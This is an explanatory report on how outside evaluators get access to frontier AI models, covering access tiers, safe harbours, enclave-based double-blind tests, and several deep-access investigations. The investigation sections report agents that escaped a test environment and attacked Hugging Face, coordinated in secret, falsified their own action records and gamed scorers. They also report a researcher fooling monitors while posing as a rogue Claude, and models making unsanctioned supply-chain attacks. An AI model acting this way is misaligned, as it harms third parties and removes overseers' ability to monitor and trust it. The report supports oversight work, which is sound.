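METR's access to GPT-5.6 included two of the main features of AL1: a version without safeguards and unedited reasoning. For Mythos 5.1, METR had API access with visible reasoning for 10 business days, half the AL1 minimum. It ran only a few tests itself and relied mainly on scores from 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic employee. This information partly made up for the limited access and let METR cover a lot quickly, but METR had to trust Anthropic for much of the evidence.

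Charnock and colleagues think companies could already offer AL2 without serious security risks by using secure servers, contracts and limits on what each tester can see. They note that developers have provided several of its features before. In January 2026, however, they wrote that outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box access on closed models. Apollo's proposal from May goes further than AL2 and would include internal signals in the minimum access for tests of deception, because a model that hides its intentions could pass a test at either of the lower levels.

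The levels are useful for describing access but are a poor guide to its value, which depends on what an evaluator is testing for. An evaluator checking for unequal treatment may gain little from AL3, while one looking for a hidden objective may find AL1 inadequate even for a minor update. The developer also has to decide whether an update is minor or low-risk before outside evaluators have tested it.

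### What a large API-only pool can settle

Ordinary API access is a good way to study the product people use, including its safeguards. Testers can measure bias, offensive answers, mistaken refusals and how easily users can get around the safeguards. A large pool of testers can also share the work. If about half of a model's answers are yes, estimating the gap in yes answers between two groups to within two percentage points takes about 9,600 prompts, or 240 each for forty testers.

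A large pool of evaluators is also good at showing that a model can do something. If one person in a thousand gets Fable to write a working attack on a bank, and others can repeat it, nobody needs to see the weights to know there is a problem. This works for dangerous abilities as well as bias, though safeguards will make successful attempts rarer.

Failure to elicit dangerous behavior is much harder to interpret than success. If every tester fails to get instructions for making a virus, the safeguards may be the only reason, and adding more testers can't show what would happen if somebody removed the safeguards. Testing that requires access to a version without safeguards and, ideally, the ability to train it further.

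A large pool of evaluators can help test for rare misbehaviour if they combine their results. Two hundred evaluators running 150 trials each would reach the 30,000 in the earlier example. They would need to test the same version of the model, use comparable tasks and report the trials in which no misbehaviour occurred. If the model behaves well because it detects that it is being tested, more trials will only increase confidence in the wrong conclusion.

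Evaluators with only API access are least able to determine whether a model has a hidden objective, whether it recognises tests without saying so, and whether the developer has secretly changed the prompt. They might find a clue to any of these by luck, but to rule them out they would need internal signals, training records or control over the system that runs the model. Even then, they could miss a form of deception that their tools were not built to detect.

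## Access programmes, legal protection and secure testing for outsiders

Anyone with a paid account can run the tests that an ordinary API allows, though doing so may break the developer's rules. To test a version without safeguards, or a model that isn't on general sale, outsiders need the developer to give them access, and developers run programmes that do this for some of them. In August 2026, Google and several partners tried out a way of testing a model without either side revealing its secrets to the other.

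### Tests that break the terms of use

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans jailbreaking Claude "without prior authorization from Anthropic", which rules out a lot of red-teaming. It also bans creating several accounts to send similar rule-breaking prompts, so testers can't get around a rate limit that way. Training another AI model on Claude's output requires authorisation too. Read literally, that would cover the small lie detectors Goyal and colleagues built, if someone trained them on Claude's transcripts.

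If Anthropic suspects that a user has broken the policy, it may warn the user, limit the account or close it. The policy exempts security research on systems the researcher owns or has permission to test, but only from the rules on breaking into computers. A researcher may therefore use Claude to attack their own server, but still needs permission to jailbreak Claude to test how it would respond to a terrorist's requests.

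Such bans are understandable. If claiming to be a researcher were enough to keep an account open, criminals would claim it too.

The bans also deter people whom developers should want to hear from. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* reports that companies had suspended researchers' accounts during good-faith work, without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. A suspension can stop all of a researcher's other work on the same model, so many researchers wait for someone else to try a kind of test, then stay close to what that person did without being suspended. Others may test milder attacks than the ones that worry them, or share their findings only with close contacts, which makes the results hard for others to check.

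These observations come from informal discussions among people who wanted more protection. They show how the rules could deter testing but don't measure how much testing the rules prevent. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reviewed seven AI companies' policies and enforcement and found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation. It also found that researchers could either wait for a reply from an unresponsive access programme or go ahead without one and risk losing their accounts.

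### What a safe harbour would protect

The 2024 proposal called for AI companies to make a legal commitment and a technical one. The legal commitment would protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits if they followed the company's disclosure policy, which sets rules for what testers may do and how they report flaws. The technical commitment would protect their accounts from suspension. Researchers need both, because they can't keep testing through a suspended account even if the company has promised not to sue.

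Someone has to decide who counts as a good-faith researcher. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* suggests that companies either let trusted universities or nonprofits authorise accounts, or give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal. One reason for involving outsiders was that researchers had a strong impression that applicants did better if they knew someone at OpenAI, and that those without connections might never get an answer.

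Advance authorisation works well for a university's own staff, but an independent tester would have to find a sponsor. An appeal process would be open to anyone, but testers would be locked out while they waited. METR had 10 business days to test Mythos 5.1, so a two-week appeal would have used up the whole period.

The proposal also covered only models that companies had already released. A promise not to punish people for testing Mythos Preview would not have helped the many researchers who couldn't use it. A protected account would also still be subject to filters. If a tester's question about a virus triggers Fable's classifiers, an Opus model answers it instead of Fable, even if the tester means well.

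A safe harbour would therefore help most with work that many API users can do, such as finding jailbreaks and offensive answers. It should be an easy way to add testers, since these users already have accounts and some are holding back from testing.

### What companies promise now

Anthropic has a safe harbour, but it doesn't cover the work most safety evaluators do. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), the company promises not to take legal action against people who look in good faith for flaws in its websites and other online systems, but it excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models". The promise therefore covers someone who finds a way to read other customers' data, but not someone who gets Claude to explain how to make a nerve agent. Anthropic welcomes reports of jailbreaks by email, but doesn't promise legal protection to the people who send them.

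Even for ordinary security flaws, Anthropic alone decides whether a researcher acted in good faith. Researchers must wait for its written notice before telling anyone else about a flaw. Anthropic says it supports their right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing.

Bounty programmes give testers clearer permission. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* offered participants early access to an unreleased safeguard and up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that consistently gets past the safeguards on many topics. That is better than a safe harbour, which provides neither money nor early access, but Anthropic also chose what to reward, which was jailbreaks that could help someone misuse the model for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The bounty didn't cover other important findings, such as evidence that Claude was deceiving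 its users.

OpenAI likewise invites hackers acting in good faith to report security flaws through a bug bounty. It ran a separate bounty for biological jailbreaks of GPT-5.5.

HackerOne (2026) tried to fill the gap in January with a standard safe harbour for AI research. An organisation that adopts it authorises good-faith testing of its AI systems and promises not to take legal action over such testing. According to CyberScoop, the protection extends to research on AI safety and unintended behaviour. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* keeps this statement separate from an older one for security research, so a company that protects people who test its website may not protect those who test its model.

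The US Justice Department set a precedent in 2022 when it announced that it would no longer seek charges over good-faith security research under the main federal anti-hacking law. That policy doesn't stop companies from suing researchers or closing their accounts. HackerOne's standard addresses the threat of lawsuits, but only at companies that adopt it.

### Who can join an access programme

Researchers who want more than permission can apply for credits or for a model with some safeguards lowered. Anthropic offers both, through separate programmes open to different groups of people.

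| Anthropic programme | Who can apply | Who decides | What they can use | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External Researcher Access | AI safety and alignment researchers | Anthropic | Public models | Anthropic, through free credits |
| AI for Science | Scientists, in more fields since August 2026 | Anthropic, after a biosecurity check | Public models | Anthropic, through free credits |
| Cyber Verification | Individuals for the lowest tier, organisations for all three | Anthropic, with the American government for the top tier | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with lowered cyber safeguards | The user |
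| Life Sciences Verification | Life science researchers | Anthropic | Mythos 5.2, for advanced biology | The user |

Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program, the obvious choice for a safety evaluator without a partnership, doesn't give access to "any nonpublic or experimental models". Anthropic describes it as a high-volume programme and keeps its unreleased models for a very limited number of pre-deployment testing partners. The programme's credits therefore let more people test models, but only models they could already have paid to test.

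That still helps, because testing for rare behaviour is expensive. Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for a science project. The maximum would just cover the $48,000 test for rare misbehaviour in the earlier example. The company also set aside 10,000 free or discounted subscription seats for scientists. It runs the competition for the credits itself and treats its decisions as final.

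Security work attracts larger sums. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in credits for organisations that help secure open-source software. Those organisations will use Claude to find flaws in other people's code, so their work will reveal little about Claude's own safety.

The verification programmes have the opposite strengths to the credits. Approved users can get a Mythos model and lower safeguards. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the safeguards on its public models block most cyber work. The cyber programme could also help outsiders measure Claude's hacking ability. A security firm with Red Team Access could have Claude attack practice machines the firm owns, and should get a realistic result, since Opus 5.5 did as well in that tier as with no safeguards.

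Universities and nonprofits can apply to that tier as organisations, but getting in is hard for anyone who isn't already in the security business. If a university lab applied as an in-house red team, Anthropic would want proof of a security programme, such as a recognised certificate or a paid bug bounty that had run for at least a year. It would also want background checks, control over the devices that staff use, and limits on outgoing network traffic. Four academics who study AI probably lack these measures, which most companies with a red team are likely to have already.

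Anthropic aims to answer Red Team applicants within two weeks, though high demand has slowed reviews. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. Approval covers work on an organisation's own systems, so a firm that tests for clients needs a second approval. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies, and the ban on unauthorised jailbreaking applies in every tier. A member could therefore measure how well Mythos hacks but would need separate permission to attack its remaining safeguards.

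Anthropic's public guide to the programme doesn't give the number of members or include a rule about publishing results on Claude itself. Applicants accept separate terms when they apply. An evaluator should read those terms before planning a critical paper, especially because Anthropic can end the access.

OpenAI runs a similar programme for security work called Trusted Access for Cyber. Liu, a technology blogger, enrolled in it and applied for Anthropic's, then compared the two in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*. Since Liu was able to enrol, OpenAI's programme is evidently open to people outside the large security firms.

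### The gap for alignment and AI research

Alignment researchers study whether a model pursues the goals its developer intended. Anthropic will give them credits, but only to use public models with the usual safeguards. Its verification programmes reduce safeguards only for work on hacking and biology. Neither suits an alignment researcher well if they want to study how Mythos behaves without the usual safeguards.

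Testing whether a model can do AI research is harder still, because Fable's safeguards against AI development can block the tests. An outside team could join both verification programmes and still have Opus, rather than Fable, answer the questions it cared about most.

METR got around this through a private arrangement. That worked well for METR, but a researcher with a good new test and no contacts at Anthropic has no way to apply. Anthropic already has a portal that checks identities, reviews evidence and assigns people to tiers. A third programme, for people who test models for dangerous AI research or deception, could use the same portal. Reviewers might find these applicants harder to judge, since alignment research has no equivalent of a penetration tester's certificate, but a record of published evaluations would be a reasonable substitute.

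### From structured access to a shared security framework

All these programmes are forms of structured access, an arrangement Toby Shevlane named in 2022, which lets the developer monitor how people use the model, restrict that use, or cut them off. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) explains why a developer would want to keep these powers. It cites researchers who removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model, for under $200 of computing. Others removed protections from a closed model through an interface for further training, but there the provider could detect the attack and revoke access.

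A research API could give evaluators the access they need that an ordinary customer API lacks, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* lists internal signals, model versions from before and after safety training, and a fixed version that the developer won't change or retire. It also notes that outsiders often can't tell whether a refusal came from the model, a separate filter or the surrounding app. A research API could label each refusal with its source.

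According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, Apollo Research proposed in July 2026 that outsiders also test models partway through training, because signs of scheming might appear then and vanish before release. In the simplest version, the evaluator writes a fixed set of tests and the developer runs them. The evaluator would need large amounts of the model's raw reasoning, which the developer might regard as a trade secret. Apollo suggests keeping the work on the developer's machines and limiting how much data can leave them.

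Developers have to weigh such requests against the risk of a leak, and until recently they had little shared guidance on how to do so. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) aims to provide some. The authors' employer, RUSI, held three workshops in late 2025 with evaluators, security specialists, policy experts and people from AI companies. The paper concludes that developers restrict access because of security concerns, while evaluators lack the information they need for a good assessment.

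Their framework starts with seven risks:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities
- manipulation of the model
- jailbreaks
- accidental exposure of secrets
- stolen credentials
- access that persists for longer than it should

A matrix shows how severe each of these risks might be for six types of access, from sending prompts to reaching the developer's computing infrastructure. A developer can use it to identify the risks of the access an evaluator wants and choose precautions to match.

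Hurel and colleagues assign each precaution, whether technical, procedural or contractual, to the developer, the evaluator or both. They draw on familiar security principles, such as giving an evaluator only the access that the test requires and removing it when the test ends. For the longer term, they want common names for levels of access (Charnock and colleagues' AL1 to AL3 could serve as these), shared standards for secure testing, and regular updates as threats and laws change.

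The framework could help outsiders get access. If a developer's security team has no standard to follow, its safest answer is to refuse a request. An agreed list of precautions makes requests easier to approve and harder to refuse on vague security grounds.

But a developer can follow all this advice and still give no outside evaluators access. The framework covers how to let evaluators in safely but leaves developers to choose them. Google paid for the project and AI companies took part, which probably made the advice more realistic but less likely to challenge the companies' control. Structured access has had this weakness from the start, because an interface that lets a developer block criminals also lets it block critics.

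Toh and Jain would take that power away from developers. They suggest three ways to decide how widely a model should be available. Developers could decide for themselves, which is quick, but nobody would verify the decision. Regulators could set thresholds in law, which would carry more authority but be slow and crude. Toh and Jain prefer an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, which would set the levels of access and the conditions for each. Auditors and red-teamers would get structured access to every model above the basic educational level.

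This would remove the developer's conflict of interest, but a public gatekeeper can be restrictive too. The American government's ban on foreign nationals using Fable 5 shut out people whom Anthropic was willing to admit, and an institute under the same government might also exclude foreign evaluators. The universities and nonprofits in the 2024 proposal seem better able to judge who is acting in good faith, though they are poorly placed to judge whether a model is too dangerous to share.

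### How the double-blind evaluation worked

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to keep an evaluator's questions secret from the developer. The paper reports a test on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model, with two outside evaluators: AVERI, a nonprofit that takes no cash from frontier AI companies, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute. AVERI used questions from MLCommons, an industry group that maintains AI benchmarks. OpenMined supplied the software that connected the parties.

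The method relies on a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose chip encrypts everything in memory, so the company that owns the computer can't read what is inside. The enclave also produces an attestation, a signed fingerprint of its software. Anyone with the expected fingerprint can compare the two to see whether somebody has changed the software.

Enclaves were designed to protect one customer from a cloud company. A double-blind evaluation has two customers, who also need protection from each other, so Trask and colleagues added rules about which code can run. The full procedure has seven steps.

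1. The developer gathers the model's weights and the code that runs it. The evaluator gathers the questions and the code that scores the answers. They agree to work together.
2. One of them rents the enclave and starts it. That party can switch it off but has no other special power.
3. Each side asks the enclave for its fingerprint and checks it.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, they can exchange a mock model and mock questions to practise on.
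5. Each side uploads its code and its secrets, encrypted, to the enclave. It may black out parts of the code that contain trade secrets.
6. Each side reviews the other's code. A program checks that the blacked-out parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.
7. When both sides have approved, the enclave runs the test and sends the results to whichever of them they chose in advance.

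The sixth step addresses a concern on each side. Google doesn't want to show AVERI how Gemini works, and AVERI doesn't want to run hidden code that might copy its questions. But the operations in any such code are small, ordinary and not secret, such as adding two lists of numbers. If AVERI knows that the hidden part contains only harmless operations, it doesn't need to know their order.

AVERI used reserved questions that no model had ever processed, covering weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Its staff decrypted and graded Gemini's answers. MINT Research reports that AVERI then gave Google a confidential report with written findings and some small-scale figures. Singapore's institute used its own private questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

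In 2024 OpenMined tried an earlier version of the technique with Anthropic and the British institute. That trial used five sample questions and GPT-2, a 2019 model that anyone could download, so neither side had anything to lose if it failed. In 2026 both the model weights and the questions were secret.

### What the pilot left open

AVERI still had to trust some code that it could not inspect or check against the approved list, because rewriting Gemini to use only open-source components would have been too much work. That weakens the guarantee in the sixth step, since a hidden function might in principle have copied the questions. Trask and colleagues say that AVERI knew about this weakness and accepted it.

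An enclave is secure if the cloud company and the chip maker don't conspire against the customer. In the pilot, Google both ran the cloud and owned the model, so AVERI's protection depended partly on the company it was evaluating. Google's services also signed and checked the attestation. Outsiders could read the source code of the enclave's operating system but could not rebuild an identical copy to confirm the fingerprint. Running the test on another company's cloud would remove some of this dependence, if Google were willing to put Gemini there.

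Model size is another obstacle. The model ran on a single graphics chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need at least 13 such chips just to hold its weights, and the connections between the chips would also need encryption. Trask and colleagues plan to try this next. They say an enclave adds less than 5% in computing overhead, but that figure comes from NVIDIA, which makes the chips.

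Most of the effort went into legal agreements, code review and coordination between the organisations rather than into computing. The 2026 attestation involved a paper with thirty authors, but Trask and colleagues hope that standard tools will eventually make an attestation as easy to check as the lock icon in a web browser.

The pilot showed that the method works, but it gave readers no safety score for Gemini, so they didn't learn how often the model produced dangerous answers. Secret questions don't prevent selective publication either. Trask and colleagues mention a company, identified by MINT Research as Meta, that tested 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and published the best result. A company could do the same with double-blind tests unless the evaluator had the right to publish every result.

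An evaluator would also want to know whether the uploaded model is the one customers use. The seven steps establish which software ran, but none of them compares the uploaded model with the public product. Adding that comparison might be simple if the developer published a fingerprint of the weights it was serving and an independent party confirmed it.

### Whether secure testing would let more people in

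Double-blind testing could bring in evaluators who have access to a model but won't reveal their questions to its developer. ARC Prize refused to reveal its questions when Fable 5 came out, and a government with classified questions about weapons has even more reason to refuse. Google DeepMind's researchers expect the method to matter most for tests of hacking ability and for government bodies. Gaining even three or four of these evaluators would be worthwhile, because they tend to be skilled and their questions are hard to replace.

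The method does not yet help outsiders whom the developer has turned away, because it begins with an agreement to work together. Each side also needs people who can review code and negotiate a contract. AVERI and Singapore's institute are better connected than the outsiders whom access programmes overlook. AVERI's director used to lead policy research at OpenAI, and Singapore's institute belongs to the international network.

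Standard contracts could let developers admit more outside evaluators. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each evaluation takes a developer 300 hours of legal and technical work, and the developer can spare 3,000 hours a year, enough for ten evaluators. If a reusable agreement and pre-approved code cut the work to 30 hours, it could admit a hundred. Small teams would gain most, because they have no staff to handle their side of the paperwork.

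Secrecy also makes misuse harder to detect, though. Structured access is safer than releasing the weights partly because the developer can watch for misuse, and Anthropic's cyber programme normally requires members to let it keep their data for that purpose. In a double-blind test the developer can't see the questions, so a dishonest evaluator with a safeguard-reduced model could ask for a working weapon design without the developer knowing. The enclave could prevent this by releasing only a score, but then the evaluator couldn't grade the answers by reading them, which is how AVERI's staff did it.

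Automated monitoring might help. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system the company is developing to check prompts and responses that stay in the customer's own infrastructure. A similar system could run inside an enclave and raise an alarm without showing the developer every question. It would need to distinguish a test of a model's weapons capabilities from an attempt to build a weapon, which existing classifiers do badly. Until somebody solves that problem, developers will probably reserve double-blind tests of their most dangerous models for evaluators they already trust.

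The pilot avoided this problem by using Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which had been on general release for a year and which Google had introduced as the fastest and cheapest model in its family. AVERI could have tested it through the public API at any time, but would have had to reveal its questions. To test Google's newest model before release, AVERI would still have needed Google's agreement.

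## What small selected teams have found with deep access

In 2026 a few outside teams tested models that were not on sale, read developers' private records, or worked in a developer's offices. If a small group with deep access can oversee AI better than a large group with ordinary accounts, these teams should have found things that the large group could not.

### METR inside four companies

METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, examined whether AI agents could start running inside a company without anyone's permission. Agents are models that carry out long tasks on their own using tools such as a command line, and AI companies already use them for much of their engineering.

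According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information, such as how their staff used them. Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report* adds that METR could read the models' written reasoning. In work covering February and March, METR looked for means, motive and opportunity.

METR judged the agents' capabilities using six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own systems. When progress was easy to check, agents finished software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

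To assess agents' motives, METR collected incidents from public documents, its own tests and the companies' private disclosures. Agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power.

The test of opportunity needed the most unusual access. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes how one METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing an evil Claude. The researcher disabled or fooled Anthropic's monitoring software with modest effort. But METR thinks the monitors would have detected the plot almost immediately if they had been reading the researcher's notes. A model has to write its plans where monitors can read them, so METR judged that the same attack would be very hard for current models.

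That judgement depends on the models being unable to plan at length without writing. METR had enough information about the models' architecture to conclude that each company's best model needed written reasoning for any long chain of thought, a conclusion nobody could reach through an API.

METR concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running through a serious attempt to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

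A public tester could have found part of this, because public models also cheat on hard tasks. But METR needed deep access to reach the reassuring half of the conclusion, about what agents could not do. It had to test the strongest models in existence, including unreleased ones, and see the defences around them. METR says this let it drop caveats that its earlier projects had needed.

METR still had to take some of the companies' claims on trust, including that they had not deliberately trained the models' reasoning to look readable. The companies also approved which private evidence METR could publish. Only Anthropic had a METR researcher attacking its monitors from the inside, so the exercise provides little evidence about the other three companies' defences.

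### Six days at OpenAI

In July, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether AI can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Hundreds of the agents escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They spent days on a project nobody had assigned, though this was not quite a rogue deployment because OpenAI had started the agents itself.

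OpenAI let three outsiders investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, interviewed nine of its researchers and read about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, mostly with AI help. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free API credits. They published a 91-page report on 26 August, the same day OpenAI released its own 37-page account, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

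*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to leave each other messages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were accidentally impossible, so they looked for a way to trick the program that scored them. They attacked mainly to learn how that program worked, and less to steal the answers.

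The agents often noted that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered telling a human, but none of them did.

Some agents also learned to falsify the records of their own actions. They did so in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. All the falsifications the investigators found were small trials, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the scoring program rather than people. Still, anyone who investigates a future incident will have to ask whether the records are genuine.

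#### Why two days were not enough

The original plan was a single two-day visit. OpenAI first provided about 80 transcripts it had selected, and added roughly 200 when the investigators asked for more. On the second visit, the team checked how complete this set was by taking 100 random messages and looking for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the team could trace only three of those to an agent in its transcripts. OpenAI ran a larger check and estimated that the set contained about 30% of the relevant activity.

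For the third visit, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, which it had found with a simple search for agents that used the message board. When the team repeated its test, it found an author or likely author for 99 of 100 messages. The team also learned on this visit that agents had succeeded in falsifying records, which became one of its main findings. If it had stopped after two days, it would have missed this and worked from a minority of the evidence without knowing how small a share it had.

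OpenAI deserves credit for inviting the investigators back, but they needed the skill to notice the gap and the persistence to keep asking.

#### What they could not examine

The team and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six covered which models took part, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, their collaboration and any concealment. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the benchmark had contributed to the behaviour. The answer was probably yes, because an impossible task gives an agent a reason to look for ways to cheat.

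The agreement did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether the agents would have done something worse, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were any good. The period it covered ended on 13 July. OpenAI has said that agents compromised more of its own systems after that date and had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. The report therefore describes one week in detail but provides little evidence on whether the same thing could happen again.

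About 95% of the agents ran on an internal prototype that OpenAI says it never intended to release. The investigators could read what this model had written but could not run it, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said its own researchers had no access either. The investigators therefore could not give the model solvable tasks to see whether it still cheated.

Many transcripts were also millions of tokens long, so the investigators relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. Sol was also the model that ran the other 5% or so of the attackers. These assistants overlooked data, invented differences between datasets and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that Sol had misled them on purpose.

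More people would not have solved this. If each transcript had only a million tokens, the whole set would contain about a billion words. Reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day, 200 people would need around eight weeks to read it once. Using another company's model as the assistant might have helped more, if OpenAI had been willing to let that model process its private data.

#### The redactions

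OpenAI could remove any private information from the report except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning, compared with over 100 in the private version, so the authors paraphrased others. It also cut some details of how the prototype was trained and used. The authors state that, except where noted, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions".

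People who saw both versions state this clearly, though readers have to trust them on it. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms" and wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the agency that investigates American air crashes.

Public API users could have found almost none of this, because they had neither the prototype nor the transcripts. They could use GPT-5.6 Sol, but the investigators thought its public safeguards would probably have blocked many of the actions in the attack. The team still had less access than METR now wants for serious incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

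### Government tests of Mythos and Astra

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview before the model was announced in April. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking puzzles. No model had solved any puzzles at that level before April 2025. Mythos also sometimes completed an attack on a simulated company network that AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. It failed on a second simulation, built around industrial equipment, after getting stuck in the ordinary computer systems that came first.

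AISI later received a newer version of Mythos Preview. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that by mid-May this version had taken over the company network in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10, and completed the industrial simulation in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six could easily be luck. But no model had completed the industrial simulation before, so the failure in April was a poor guide to what Mythos could do a month later.

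Both networks were easier to attack than real ones because they had no defenders and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended company. The model might have done better with a higher token limit, since it was still making progress when it reached 100 million tokens.

AISI then built a harder company network called Zero Energy. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the network's design had been through a security review and that nobody had deliberately planted a way to break in. GPT-6.2 Astra took it over in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

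The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) stresses that no security team was watching, that a setup error gave the model a head start, and that AISI had the cyber safeguards switched off. The head start weakens the claim that the model could do this from scratch, but it doesn't explain the gap between Astra and Sol if both models benefited from the same error.

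Outsiders could not have produced the Mythos results, because only approved organisations had access to the model. GPT-6 Astra was publicly available, but AISI warns that its test results do not describe the public version with safeguards on. An ordinary customer repeating the test would probably have measured the effect of the safeguards.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and AISI published its test results on 1 December, which was late for anyone deciding whether to use the model. OpenAI had rated the model "Critical" for hacking at launch, so AISI's results supported a warning the company had already given.

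CAISI, the American counterpart, has made less of its work public. *US to evaluate upcoming models* reports that leading American companies agreed to let the government test their models before release for risks involving hacking, biological weapons and chemical weapons, but the government did not disclose the terms. CAISI's score for Mythos Preview on ExploitBench is public, but it seems to have published no full report on that model or on either version of Astra. NIST, its parent agency, lists an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro among the results CAISI published this year, but that is a Chinese open-weight model that any outsider could also have tested.

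Unpublished tests can still be useful. CAISI evaluated GPT-5.6 before the government approved its release, and officials could act on the results. But other evaluators can't check or learn from unpublished results, so CAISI's privileged access has done less for outside scrutiny than AISI's. The government has since renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

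### When several teams test the same model

GPT-6 Astra is a good case for comparing teams because Irregular had also tested it. Each of Irregular's short tasks covers one skill, while AISI's network requires many skills in sequence.

| Test | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short network attacks | Irregular | 94% | 100% |
| Short tasks in finding and exploiting flaws | Irregular | 85% | 100% |
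| Short tasks in avoiding detection | Irregular | 51% | 52% |
| Taking over Zero Energy | AISI | No successes | 11 of 11 completed runs |

The short tasks were too easy to show how much the two models differed. Sol scored 94% on network attacks, which left Astra little room to score higher. The difference was much larger on AISI's test, probably because one unsolved step is enough to stop a long attack.

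The two teams seem to disagree about well-protected targets, most likely because they mean different things by "hardened". Irregular found that Astra could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets", yet Astra beat AISI's hardened network every time it completed a run. Astra was no better than Sol at avoiding detection and failed about half of those tasks, which would matter a great deal against an alert security team. Zero Energy had no such team. Someone who read only AISI's result might overestimate the danger to a company with good monitoring, while someone who read only Irregular's might underestimate the danger to a company that relies on sound network design.

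AISI's findings were also less favourable to Astra than OpenAI's. At launch, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) said Astra stayed within its authorised scope better than Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Twenty-five days later, AISI reported that in its own simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people will install) more often than earlier OpenAI models.

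Both results could be right. Most coding tasks give a model little incentive to attack anyone, so it can behave better on average but worse in the rare situations that do. OpenAI also admitted that Astra was less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning. If the monitor relied on that reasoning, flags may have fallen partly because it missed some misbehaviour.

This is also the government finding a public tester was most likely to make. Astra was on general release, so a team with a well-designed simulation might have seen the same behaviour if the safeguards did not interfere. AISI's advantage here may have come as much from its skill at building simulations as from its access.

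All three investigations found cheating. AISI tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on hacking tasks, and all five tried to get around the rules, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. METR found widespread cheating at the four companies it studied, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had set out to cheat. AISI's finding is stronger corroboration than another METR report would be, because METR staff worked on both of the other investigations and might share the same blind spots.

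### How long testers get before release

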